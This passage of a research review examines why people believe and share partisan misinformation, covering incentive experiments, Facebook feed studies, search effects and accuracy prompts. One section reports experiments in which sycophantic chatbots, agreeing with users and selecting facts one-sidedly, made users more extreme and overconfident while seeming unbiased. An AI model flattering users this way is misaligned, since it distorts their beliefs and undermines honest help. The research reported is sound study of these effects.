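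Thaler let half of the participants revise their guesses, and they moved more readily towards welcome messages than unwelcome ones. This is hard to explain if they were answering only to cheer for their party, because they could already have done that in their first guess. The second screen may also have made people think again and recall more facts that favoured their side, so that they were correcting a hasty guess. They spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which suggests that they didn't linger over good news but doesn't show what they were thinking about.

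Thaler's experiment is the best evidence that wishes affect what people believe, but it cannot show how much of people's bias in judging real headlines comes from wishes. Readers know things that bear on the content of real headlines, and Thaler designed the experiment to exclude the effect of such knowledge.

### Paying people to be right

If people believe news partly because it suits them, a reward for accuracy should make their beliefs less partisan. Across four experiments with 3,364 Americans, *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* found that a payment of up to one dollar cut the partisan gap in belief by about 30%. Most of the change came from greater belief in true news that suited the other side. In the first experiment, unpaid participants rated 38% of these true headlines as accurate, while paid participants rated 52% as accurate. Payment had no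 significant effect on belief in false news, whichever side it suited.

Paid participants might have guessed what fact-checkers would say. To test this, the researchers told another, unpaid group that most people value accuracy and that its members would get feedback on their answers. This raised belief in unwelcome true news by roughly 60% as much as payment did. It did not significantly reduce the overall partisan gap, so the test only partly answers the objection.

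Most of those headlines had been in circulation for some time, so readers might have recalled the truth if they tried. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, therefore used claims that almost nobody would have seen. They took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, cut each to the length of a tweet and reversed half of them. Without payment, participants accepted 52% of the false statements that suited their side and 26% of those that did not. When they gained or lost ten cents per answer, the figures were 42% and 25%. Unlike in the earlier experiments, payment reduced belief in false statements that suited their side, and it reduced the partisan gap across true and false statements by a third.

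Raising the stakes to $1.50 per answer did no better, reducing the gap by only 22%. Stein and colleagues then gave people 50 cents for accepting a true statement, took away $1.50 for accepting a false one, and did neither when they rejected a statement. Under these rules, people should accept a statement only if they are at least 75% sure it is true. If they had been using their politics to choose an answer when they were unsure, most of the gap should have disappeared, but about 60% of it remained.

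Most partisan belief thus seems to be sincere, in the sense that people will bet on it, but that doesn't tell us where it came from. Someone who has talked themselves into a claim will bet on it as readily as someone with good evidence, so the part of the gap that remains when people are paid for accuracy could be motivated reasoning or ordinary prior belief. The part that disappears could be motivated reasoning that people can switch off, or just cheering for their side. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how much motivated reasoning there is.

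### Giving people time to think

Some theories hold that people use their reasoning to defend their side, so more thought should make them more partisan. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this with 1,635 Americans. Participants first judged each headline under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then judged it again without either constraint. Reconsidering reduced belief in false headlines but left belief in true ones, and the partisan gap, about the same. Similarly, Sultan and colleagues (2022) found that hurrying people made them worse at telling true from false without changing their response bias.

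Thinking therefore seems to improve accuracy but have little effect on partisanship in either direction. But people in these experiments had only seconds or minutes with a headline, so we can't infer from them what happens when someone spends an evening looking for reasons to dismiss a story.

### Identity, lack of reflection and familiarity

The best-known motivational theory comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she may lose her friends' respect if she disagrees with them. It can therefore make sense for her to believe what her group believes, even against the scientific consensus. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. It can occur even in people who have no passion for politics. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, few people define themselves by ideology, but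 the people they are close to tend to share values that have political significance.

Kahan's theory fits Thaler's results well, but there is less support for the prediction usually attached to it, that people who reason better will be more partisan because they are better at defending their group's position. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, tested this on 1,353 people in Argentina, who judged fact-checked statements by politicians. Participants were much more willing to believe statements that suited their politics, but high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not reliably more biased than low scorers. If the prediction holds at all, the effect is probably small, like the one in the American meta-analysis. People could still be protecting their group identity through a quick reaction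 that takes no skill, which would also fit the results of Bago and colleagues.

Pennycook and Rand defend nearly the opposite view, that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think. In *Why Do People Fall for Fake News* (2022), they argue that reason promotes accurate beliefs in many and perhaps most cases. The experiment on second thoughts supports them on accuracy. But although a failure to think explains why people make mistakes, it doesn't explain why those mistakes favour their own side. It also can't account for Thaler's results, because no amount of thought would have told participants which source had sent a message. Perez Santangelo and Solovey found no reliable link between reflection and discernment. Payment and extra thought also had rather different effects, since payment mostly raised belief in true news from the other side, while extra thought lowered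 belief in false news.

Familiarity can make a story more believable without a motive to believe it or a failure to think. Repeated statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that seeing a fake headline just once made people rate it as more accurate later, even when it went against their politics. The effect lasted at least a week. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* cites earlier research that found paying people to be accurate does not remove the effect. Familiarity is therefore a serious rival explanation of the partisan gap, as Sultan and colleagues accept.

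Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Stein and colleagues found a gap of more than 25 points on statements that participants had almost certainly never seen. They admit that the statements may have resembled things participants had heard before, but familiarity in that sense means little more than prior belief. Thaler's messages are even harder to explain this way, because each one referred to a guess the participant had just made.

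Prior beliefs can explain most of the results of headline experiments, including the large gap on new claims. But they can't explain Thaler's 9 points, and they explain the effect of payment only if paid participants were guessing at the official answer. Motivated reasoning therefore probably plays some part. Hutmacher and colleagues also think that both are at work, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes when people judge real news.

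Even if prior beliefs explain most of the bias, it is reasonable only to the extent that people formed those beliefs reasonably. Hutmacher and colleagues stress that people choose which sources to trust rather than passively absorbing information. The doubter in the example above may have got her 0.20 from a single partisan channel. She could then apply Bayes' rule correctly and still lose trust in a sound outlet because it reported a real scandal, and give its next true report too little weight.

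## Do people seek out news that agrees with them?

The reliability of a reader's prior beliefs depends on the news she based them on, so it matters how she gets that news. People moderately prefer news that agrees with them, but they often drop this preference when the other side's arguments are useful to them. On Facebook, they see more posts from their own political side than from the other. Yet when researchers reduced the number of like-minded posts users saw for three months, their political attitudes did not measurably change.

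Discussions of "echo chambers" often conflate these findings. A conservative's Facebook feed may be full of conservative posts because she chose the sources herself, because her relatives are conservatives who post a lot, or because Facebook's ranking software put their posts at the top. Only the first of these is selective exposure. The posts also may not have affected her views, which she may have held before she joined.

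### What people choose

Psychologists have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s, usually by asking people for their opinions and then offering them something to read or hear. In one experiment from 1961, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then chose between two speeches. Most chose the speech that agreed with them. Other experiments found no such preference, or the opposite one, and psychologists who reviewed the research in 1965 concluded that the evidence was against such a preference as often as for it. They suspected that people hear views they agree with mainly because those views are common around them.

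Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 of these studies, with just under 8,000 participants. They found that people preferred information that agreed with them by an average of 0.36 standard deviations (*d* = 0.36). They convert this to odds of 1.92 to 1, so if 100 people each had to pick one of two articles, about 66 would pick the one that agreed with them. The last column of the table gives the same conversion for some of their other results.

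| Situation | Preference for agreeable information (*d*) | People out of 100 who would pick the agreeable item |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66 |
| Political issues | 0.46 | 70 |
| Business decisions | 0.20 | 59 |
| Closed-minded people | 0.69 | 78 |
| Open-minded people | 0.11 | 55 |
| Agreeable information is more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73 |
| Disagreeable information is more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33 |

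In the last row, researchers had given participants a reason to want the other side's arguments, for example by telling them to prepare for a debate. This row covers only 11 groups of participants, but the reversal is large. People will look for opposing views when they need them, though most news readers aren't preparing for a debate.

Hart and colleagues think the preference comes mostly from a wish to defend one's views. They found that people who felt sure of their position were less selective (0.23) than people who felt unsure (0.45). If people chose agreeable articles just because they expected them to be more accurate, the surest people should have been the most selective. But the difference is less clear under a stricter statistical model, so it only hints that people are defending their views.

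The average is probably too low for the general public. University students made up 84% of the groups, and the 13 groups that included non-students showed a preference of 0.66. The studies are also old, with half the groups coming from work published by 1981. The typical participant chose from two items that agreed with their view and two that disagreed, which is not much like scrolling through a phone. Counting choices also can't distinguish people who enjoy agreement from people who dislike being contradicted.

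A recent laboratory study, *Assessing Susceptibility Factors of Confirmation Bias in News Feed Reading* (Boonprakong, Pareek and colleagues, 2025), comes a little closer to social media. It showed 42 people in Melbourne short opinion posts about abortion, same-sex marriage and vegetarianism, four on each side of each topic. For each topic, participants first ranked the eight headlines by how much they wanted to read them. They then read the posts in a feed, did some sums to clear their heads, and wrote down everything they could remember. Finally, they rated how reliable, clear and sensible each post was.

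People's agreement with a post affected which headlines they wanted to read. The effect was about twice as strong for posts they saw as taking a firm side, and about twice as strong among the more liberal half of the participants. People who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not detectably less selective than those who scored low. Low scorers remembered posts they disagreed with better than posts they agreed with, the opposite of what confirmation bias would predict, while high scorers showed no significant difference. Vedejová and Čavojová had also failed to find confirmation bias in recall.

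The sample was small and recruited through a university network, and 40 of the 42 participants scored on the liberal side of a conservative-to-liberal scale. Ranking headlines also had no consequences for them. Still, the result is consistent with older research on choice, and it suggests that the preference shows more clearly with bluntly partisan headlines than with mild ones.

### What people are shown

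People don't individually choose much of what appears in their social media feeds. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had access to data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States, about 231 million. They used Facebook's software to estimate each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), then gave each Page or group the average score of its audience. They classified sources at 0.4 or below as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

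From late June to late September 2020, the median user saw 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side, with the rest from sources in between. Very one-sided feeds were less common than the phrase "echo chamber" suggests. About one in five users got more than 75% of their content from like-minded sources, and slightly more than one in five got less than 25%.

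These figures classify content by who posted it, not by what it said. A baby picture posted by a conservative user's conservative cousin counts as like-minded content. Only 6.9% of what the median user saw was about politics, and 6.7% was news. The figures also don't show how much of the imbalance comes from users' choices, from having friends like themselves, or from ranking.

Most like-minded content isn't false, so measuring it doesn't show how much fake news people see. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) used data from the same project to measure exposure to Pages, groups, accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, according to an article by misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu on the University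 of Technology Sydney's website.

Although the median was low, exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook in 2020 was concentrated in a minority of users. About 53 million of the 231 million accounts (23%) received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, nearly six million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and groups.

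### Whether it changes them

People with one-sided feeds tend to have stronger views, but they may have held those views before their feeds became one-sided. To test the effect of the feed itself, Nyhan and colleagues recruited 23,377 consenting Facebook users and randomly chose half of them. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in those users' feeds. The researchers surveyed both halves before and after the presidential election.

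The change cut like-minded content from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%, or from about 143 posts a day to 92. More of the difference went to sources in between, whose share rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, than to the other side, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. People also saw slightly less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation (0.55% against 0.76%). But they became more likely to comment on or share the like-minded posts they saw, so part of their preference remained.

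None of this had a measurable effect on eight main outcomes, which included hostility to the other party, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. They also looked for effects among particular kinds of user, such as those with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, and none of 272 comparisons was statistically significant.

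Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues studied fake news more directly. During the same election, they cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms for half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. They tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and discernment, and again found no measurable effect, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

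According to Rizoiu, the researchers' change removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical participant viewed on Facebook each day, and 12 of about 1,050 on Instagram. I would not expect removing so few posts to change anyone's politics.

 It would take a much larger dose to test what a feed full of falsehoods does.

Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, studied social media use without altering anyone's feed. He combined records of people's online activity with two large surveys, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, each of which questioned the same Americans repeatedly. He could therefore compare people with themselves over time as well as with each other, which removes the effect of fixed differences such as upbringing. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more was not associated with a statistically significant decline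 in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, and it concerns social media use in general rather than agreeable news. But it covers Twitter, YouTube and COVID-19, which the Meta experiments left out.

### How far to trust the null results

Rizoiu notes that from about early November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of falsehoods on Facebook. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a companion experiment and estimated that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The control groups therefore had less untrustworthy content in their feeds than usual.

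This is a good reason not to treat late 2020 as typical, but it explains little of the null results. Without a 24% cut, the second experiment would have removed about four Facebook posts a day instead of three. The measures also can't explain the finding that half of the median user's content came from like-minded sources, because those data end in September.

The short duration is a more serious problem, which the studies do not resolve. Even three months, which is long for an experiment, is short compared with how long people hold political opinions. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed with age or years spent on Facebook, but they accept that they could not measure the effects of years of earlier use. They also point out that removing agreeable content may not have an equal and opposite effect to adding it, which they avoided for ethical reasons.

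Volunteers may differ from other users too. Those in the first experiment used Facebook more than most people and saw more like-minded content. Nyhan and colleagues weighted their results to match the wider population of users and found very similar results with and without the weights. But weighting can't correct for everything that makes people willing to let researchers watch them. This problem doesn't affect the exposure figures, which cover all active users.

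Many critics worry about Meta's role in the research, and the project's own independent evaluator called the researchers' arrangement with the company "independence by permission". Twelve of the 2026 study's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees. The academics took no money from the company. In the 2023 study, they registered their analysis plan before they had the data and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication. These safeguards make it unlikely that Meta suppressed an unfavorable result. They give less protection against measurement problems, because the researchers relied on Meta's systems to classify users as conservative and sources as untrustworthy.

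The study counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, so it measured exposure only to sources that had already been caught. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of everything fact-checkers flagged. If political content is similar, the 1.1% figure excludes most of the misleading content that matters, and the experiment left most of it in people's feeds.

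Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues looked separately at the minority with very bad feeds, but their estimates for this group are less precise, so they could have missed an effect on a few heavy users.

Experiments of this kind could not detect how ranking affects what people across the platform post. The first changed the feeds of nearly 12,000 people and the second those of about 8,000, out of more than 200 million users, too few to have had much effect on posting overall. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn which messages spread under a ranking system, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. Ranking could have this effect even if no reader's beliefs changed when researchers adjusted her feed.

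The experiments are good evidence against the popular idea that a platform could calm politics within a few months by showing people fewer posts from their own side. They are much weaker evidence that one-sided news is harmless over many years. The 2020 exposure figures may be out of date, since Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

### Questions that carry their own answers

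People can also end up with information that agrees with them without choosing a source, because of how they word a question. Someone who suspects that caffeine is bad for her may type "caffeine dangers" into a search engine. She will get pages about the dangers of caffeine and may come away more convinced.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 experiments on subjects such as nuclear energy, crime rates and caffeine. People's existing beliefs influenced their search terms, which produced narrow results that limited how much they changed their minds. This happened with both Google and ChatGPT. Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches did little good, but it helped to change the search engine or chatbot so that it gave broader answers to the same narrow question.

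This closely resembles Wason's number game, where students tested their guesses on cases that fitted them, even though they had no prior belief to defend. A person who searches for "caffeine dangers" may likewise be testing an idea in the most natural way, but a search engine can nearly always find something that supports it.

Searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked some participants to search online before judging news articles, and found this effect across five experiments. It was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Someone who copies a phrase from an invented story into a search engine may find mainly other sites repeating the story, particularly if it is new. Few readers of a false story ever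 come across the fact-check.

The search words here come from the story, not the reader's politics, so this is not confirmation bias in the usual sense. But it does qualify the finding by Bago and colleagues that thinking again reduces belief in false headlines, because looking things up sometimes increased that belief.

A chatbot can go further than a search engine because it can argue for the user's view. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while conversations with the ones that challenged them made people less so. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. The one-sided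 selection of facts accounted for the more extreme views, while the flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

These effects don't necessarily conflict with the null results from Facebook. A chatbot conversation concentrates on one subject, and the researchers measured people's views straight afterwards, whereas the Facebook studies looked for broad changes over weeks of ordinary life. The chatbot effects may not last. The researchers also set up their chatbots to agree or disagree, so the results don't show how an ordinary chatbot behaves.

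Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested that with a version of Wason's number game. Their 557 participants tried to discover a rule with help from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be agreeable. When people instead saw random examples that fitted the true rule, they discovered it about five times as often. These results may not apply to news. Chatbots instructed to argue against a false belief can weaken it, but a user who asks for help with her own theory hasn't given that instruction.

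## Why do people share false stories that suit their side?

People share many false stories that they would not call true if asked. How well a story fits their politics affects whether they share it more than whether they believe it. Its truth has far less effect on sharing. Researchers offer four main explanations: people don't think about accuracy while they scroll, they want to damage the other party, they share out of habit, or they react to a headline without reading further. Experiments best support the first explanation, but reminding people about accuracy has had only small effects on real platforms.

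### The gap between believing and sharing

For *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter and said they would consider sharing political content. Each participant saw 36 headlines, half of them true and equal numbers favouring each party. The researchers randomly assigned participants to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it.

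| | Called accurate | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between true and false headlines | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Gap between headlines that suited the participant's politics and headlines that did not | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |
| False headlines that suited the participant's politics | 18.2% | 37.4% |

One of the false headlines was "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests". Only 15.7% of Republicans called it accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it. Even if everyone who called it accurate would also consider sharing it, that leaves more than a third of Republicans who would consider sharing it without calling it accurate.

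Participants in this experiment said only whether they "would consider sharing" a headline, and nobody actually shared anything. But Pennycook and colleagues point to an earlier study of real Twitter users, in which political fit also predicted sharing much better than truth did. A harder problem is that asking people about accuracy makes them think about it. Someone scrolling through Facebook may assume that a story is true or have no opinion about it, and Pennycook and colleagues accept that they can't tell which. The 18.2% therefore measures what people believe when they stop to consider a headline, which may be less than they believe when they share it.

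Belief still affects what people pass on. In *Fake news zealots*, t'Serstevens, Piccillo and Grigoriev (2022) showed 121 people recruited in Britain an imitation of Twitter with 32 posts about American politics. Participants could like, retweet, comment on or ignore each post, and afterwards they earned money for judging correctly which posts were true. They reacted more to posts they believed, and belief made a bigger difference when the post was fake. However, only three of the 32 posts were outright fakes, so the result may have more to do with those three posts than with fake news in general. The study also counted likes and comments as reactions, so it didn't measure sharing alone.

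### Not thinking about accuracy

Pennycook and colleagues argue that people who share doubtful stories do care whether the stories are true, but social media draws their attention to other things, such as pleasing their followers. When the researchers asked people how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important". Pennycook and colleagues accept that answer as sincere, although people might have given it to look good.

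If so, a reminder about accuracy should be enough to change what people share, whereas people who didn't care about accuracy would ignore it. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in two experiments with about 1,500 participants. Half first rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare another study. This task served as an accuracy prompt, a short message that makes people think about accuracy before they decide what to share. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share each of 24 political headlines.

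The prompt made people less willing to share false headlines but barely changed their willingness to share true ones. The gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines was 2.0 times as large with the prompt as without it in one experiment, and 2.4 times in the other. The prompt had the most effect on the headlines people found least plausible, as one would expect if it reminded them of doubts they already had. In a third experiment, rating how funny a headline was had no such effect, so the content of the question mattered.

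Pennycook and colleagues then tried to measure how much each cause contributes. In an experiment with 710 people, those who rated the accuracy of every headline just before saying whether they would share it shared fewer false headlines than those who gave no ratings. The researchers attributed the difference to inattention, and estimated that it explains 51% of the sharing of false headlines. They attributed another 33% to people who believed the headlines, and 16% to people who were willing to share headlines they had just rated inaccurate.

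That 16% is probably too low. People who have just told a researcher that a story is false may be embarrassed to admit they would share it, even if they would happily do so at home. Partisanship may also contribute to the 33%, since people more readily believe false stories that suit them.

The researchers also sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. They asked each user how accurate one non-political headline was. They randomly chose the day each user got the message, so they could compare users who had just received it with those still waiting. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources that users shared rose by 2.1%, or by 4.8% excluding days on which they would not have tweeted anyway.

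The message improved the news sources in plain retweets but not in posts where users added their own words. This fits the inattention explanation, because a plain retweet takes less thought. But the experiment has little to do with fake news in the strict sense. Before the message, only 0.9% of the news sites in these users' links were fake news sites, while 45.7% were hyperpartisan. The message mainly led people to link a little less to sites like Breitbart and a little more to newspapers like the *New York Times*.

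### Hostility to the other side

Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, reached a very different conclusion by looking at what people had actually shared. They surveyed about 2,300 American Twitter users in the winter of 2018–19 and, with permission, collected 2.7 million of their tweets. Of these, 85,344 linked to national news sites, including 3,269 to sites with a history of publishing fake news.

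People who disliked the other party most were the most likely to share fake news, especially if they were Republicans. Political knowledge and cognitive reflection were largely unrelated to sharing it. Dislike of the other party also predicted how much people shared from mainstream outlets. *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, a Brookings piece by three of the researchers, argues that partisans look for stories that make their opponents look bad, and that fake news is just an extreme source of them.

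They use this idea to explain why Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats. They analysed the tone of more than 500,000 headlines and found that centrist and pro-Democratic mainstream outlets were harsher about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones. Pro-Republican mainstream outlets were equally harsh about both. Only the pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently harsher about Democrats. Democrats who wanted to attack Republicans could therefore find suitable stories in mainstream newspapers, while Republicans who wanted to attack Democrats often had to look elsewhere. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the mainstream media are biased, because Trump's presidency was an unusual time and the events themselves may have produced more bad news about Republicans.

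Other psychologists have also favoured partisan motives as an explanation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites an analysis in which a model based on partisan motives explained the sharing of misinformation better than any other single model.

But the Twitter study is a weak test of the inattention explanation. Knowledgeable and reflective people can be distracted too, and measures of knowledge and reflection don't show what people were thinking about when they retweeted. In PsyPost's *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter* (2021), Osmundsen and colleagues say they are reluctant to make strong causal claims because their data are correlational. For example, people who spend hours a day on political news might become more hostile and also share more of everything.

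People may also share partisan news as much to connect with their own side as out of hostility to the other. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, combined a study of 1,308 Twitter users with two experiments on a further 3,372 people, and found that a key reason people share partisan news is that they think their audience is on the same side.

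### Testing inattention against hostility

Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested both explanations in one experiment in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*. In May 2021, they recruited American party supporters. The main analysis covered 785 of them, all of whom used Facebook or Twitter and shared political news. Participants first played two rounds of a game with what they thought was a supporter of the other party but was actually a computer program. The program gave half of the participants $8 in each round and the other half nothing, and told them that their politics was part of the reason. Half of each group then answered an accuracy prompt. Finally, everyone rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share true and false headlines from around the 2020 election.

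The accuracy prompt widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.14 points. Meeting the generous opponent made people less hostile to the other party but changed the gap by only 0.01 points. They were no less willing to share false headlines, including those that suited their own side.

This counts against the hostility explanation, but not decisively, because the game reduced hostility by only 0.15 standard deviations. The results are compatible with a drop of up to 0.05 points in people's willingness to share false headlines. If the effect grows in proportion to the change in hostility, a full standard deviation less hostility could lower that willingness by about a third of a point. People also rated headlines that suited their side about a full point higher for sharing, whether the headlines were true or false, and the game's small act of generosity did little to change that.

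The result for the accuracy prompt is also fragile. It is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. It also disappears in the broader sample specified in the registered plan, which includes people who don't share political news. Calianos and colleagues argue that those people were only guessing about something they never do. That is a sensible reason to leave them out, but doing so departed from the plan. The experiment adds modest support for accuracy prompts and suggests that making partisans like each other slightly more is not a quick way to reduce the sharing of false stories.

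### Habit, reward and unread links

People may also share without any particular aim. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue from studies of 2,476 people that the design of social media trains users to share. Users learn from likes and comments which posts attract attention. After enough repetition, seeing a similar post prompts them to share it with little thought about the consequences. In one experiment, people who had earned rewards for sharing misinformation kept sharing more of it than others after the rewards stopped.

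Madrid (2023), writing for the University of Southern California, reports that the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits spread about 30% to 40% of the fake news, two to three times their share of the group. This is partly true by definition, since people who often share news will share more false stories along with more true ones.

Transparent Replications tried to reproduce one of this paper's studies, on whether accuracy prompts work on habitual sharers, using the original data and code. It found many problems, which it describes in *Report #12*. The paper's broader argument about rewards doesn't depend on that study, but I would not rely on the paper to show that prompts fail with habitual sharers.

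Habit alone doesn't explain why the false stories people share tend to suit their side. But it could if most of their followers agree with them, because partisan stories would then earn the most likes. This would fit Marie and Petersen's finding about audiences.

Many people share news without opening it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020, and found that people had not clicked the link in about 75% of shares. People did this more often with politically extreme stories and stories that matched their own politics, and partisans did it more than politically neutral users. S. Shyam Sundar, the study's corresponding author, told Penn State that he had assumed people read and thought about what they shared.

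Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere, but the 75% figure still suggests that sharing usually involves little effort. Sharing without reading fits better with inattention or habit than with a lack of information. Participants in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues saw only a headline, a picture and a sentence, yet they were good at telling true from false when asked. Opening a fabricated article may not help much, since it will usually support its own headline.

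### What prompts achieve on real platforms

If inattention is a major cause of sharing false stories, reminders about accuracy should also reduce it outside the laboratory. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports a trial that a team at Meta ran on 33 million American Facebook users in early 2023. Accuracy prompts replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary adverts for users in the treatment group over three weeks. Some users, for example, saw tips for thinking critically before sharing, and others saw a nine-second video that encouraged them to check for accuracy.

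Among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the prompt lowered the probability of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6% in relative terms. For every 1,000 of these users who would otherwise have shared misinformation in that hour, about 974 still did. The prompt had no detectable effect on people who had not recently shared misinformation, and over the full three weeks it had no detectable effect on either group.

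In a second set of trials, on Twitter, researchers ran the prompts as adverts, showing people about three a day for at least eight days. Active users who had recently shared low-quality content shared 3.7% less of it, and the estimated reduction was 6.3% among those who saw at least one advert. The effect did not fade during the campaign, perhaps because the researchers used 50 different videos to keep people from ignoring them. A fourth trial, on less active users who had not shared such content recently, found no effect.

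These reductions are smaller than the 9% to 10% typical of survey experiments, and Lin and Pennycook give good reasons why. Many users scroll past adverts without looking, and the systems that classify posts as misinformation make mistakes, which hides part of any real effect. They also argue that small effects can add up, because each person who doesn't share a false story leaves their followers with one fewer to pass on. Prompts are cheap and need no fact-checker, so even a 3% reduction may be worth having. But a reminder that wears off within hours would have to appear constantly, and nobody has shown that it would still work after a year.

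### Who does most of the sharing

A small number of people share most fake news. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. Just 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sources.

These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 59% of them were women and 64% were registered Republicans. The average supersharer posted about 16 links to political news a day, nearly three of them to fake news sources. They don't appear to have been bots, since at most about 7% looked automated and their posting times were much like other people's. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, mostly made by hand. About 5% of the voters in the study followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available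 to their average follower.

This concentration may help explain why researchers disagree about motives. In a headline experiment, each participant judges the same number of headlines, so the results describe a typical participant. A random sample of 785 voters on Twitter would include only two or three supersharers. In a study that counts links on Twitter, like the one by Osmundsen and colleagues, people who share a lot count for far more. Inattention could explain why an ordinary user occasionally retweets a false story, while hostility or habit could explain why a few people do it every day. This is still a guess, because nobody knows what drives supersharers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues say that they may be political activists, sharing falsehoods by mistake, or trying to mislead people.

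Calianos and colleagues found a hint that prompts work only on some people. They measured "need for chaos", a wish to see the political system destroyed. The prompt widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.32 points among people who scored low on this, and had no measurable effect on people who scored high. But this difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests either, and it disappears if one leaves out two headlines that were arguably misleading rather than false.

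Some people share a doubtful story because they want to find out whether it is true. *No one is immune to misinformation* reports a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, in which 24% were willing to share something that might be false. When asked why they had shared information they were unsure about, 38% said that they wanted a second opinion on whether it was true, about 37% that it seemed interesting, and 12% that it was entertaining. An accuracy prompt is unlikely to stop people who want a second opinion, because they are already thinking about accuracy, and their followers may not realise that they were asking a question.

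## Do corrections backfire?

Corrections very rarely make people believe a false story more strongly. Many journalists and researchers feared for years that corrections would backfire in this way, mainly because of a 2010 paper that tested small groups of students. Researchers who later looked for the same effect in thousands of people mostly failed to find it.

A correction backfires when it leaves people believing a false claim more than they would have without it. A correction that changes nobody's mind has failed but not backfired. One that works at first and then wears off hasn't backfired either, because people only return to their original level of belief. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, note that many studies said to have found one kind of backfire show only this fading.

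### The Iraq weapons experiment

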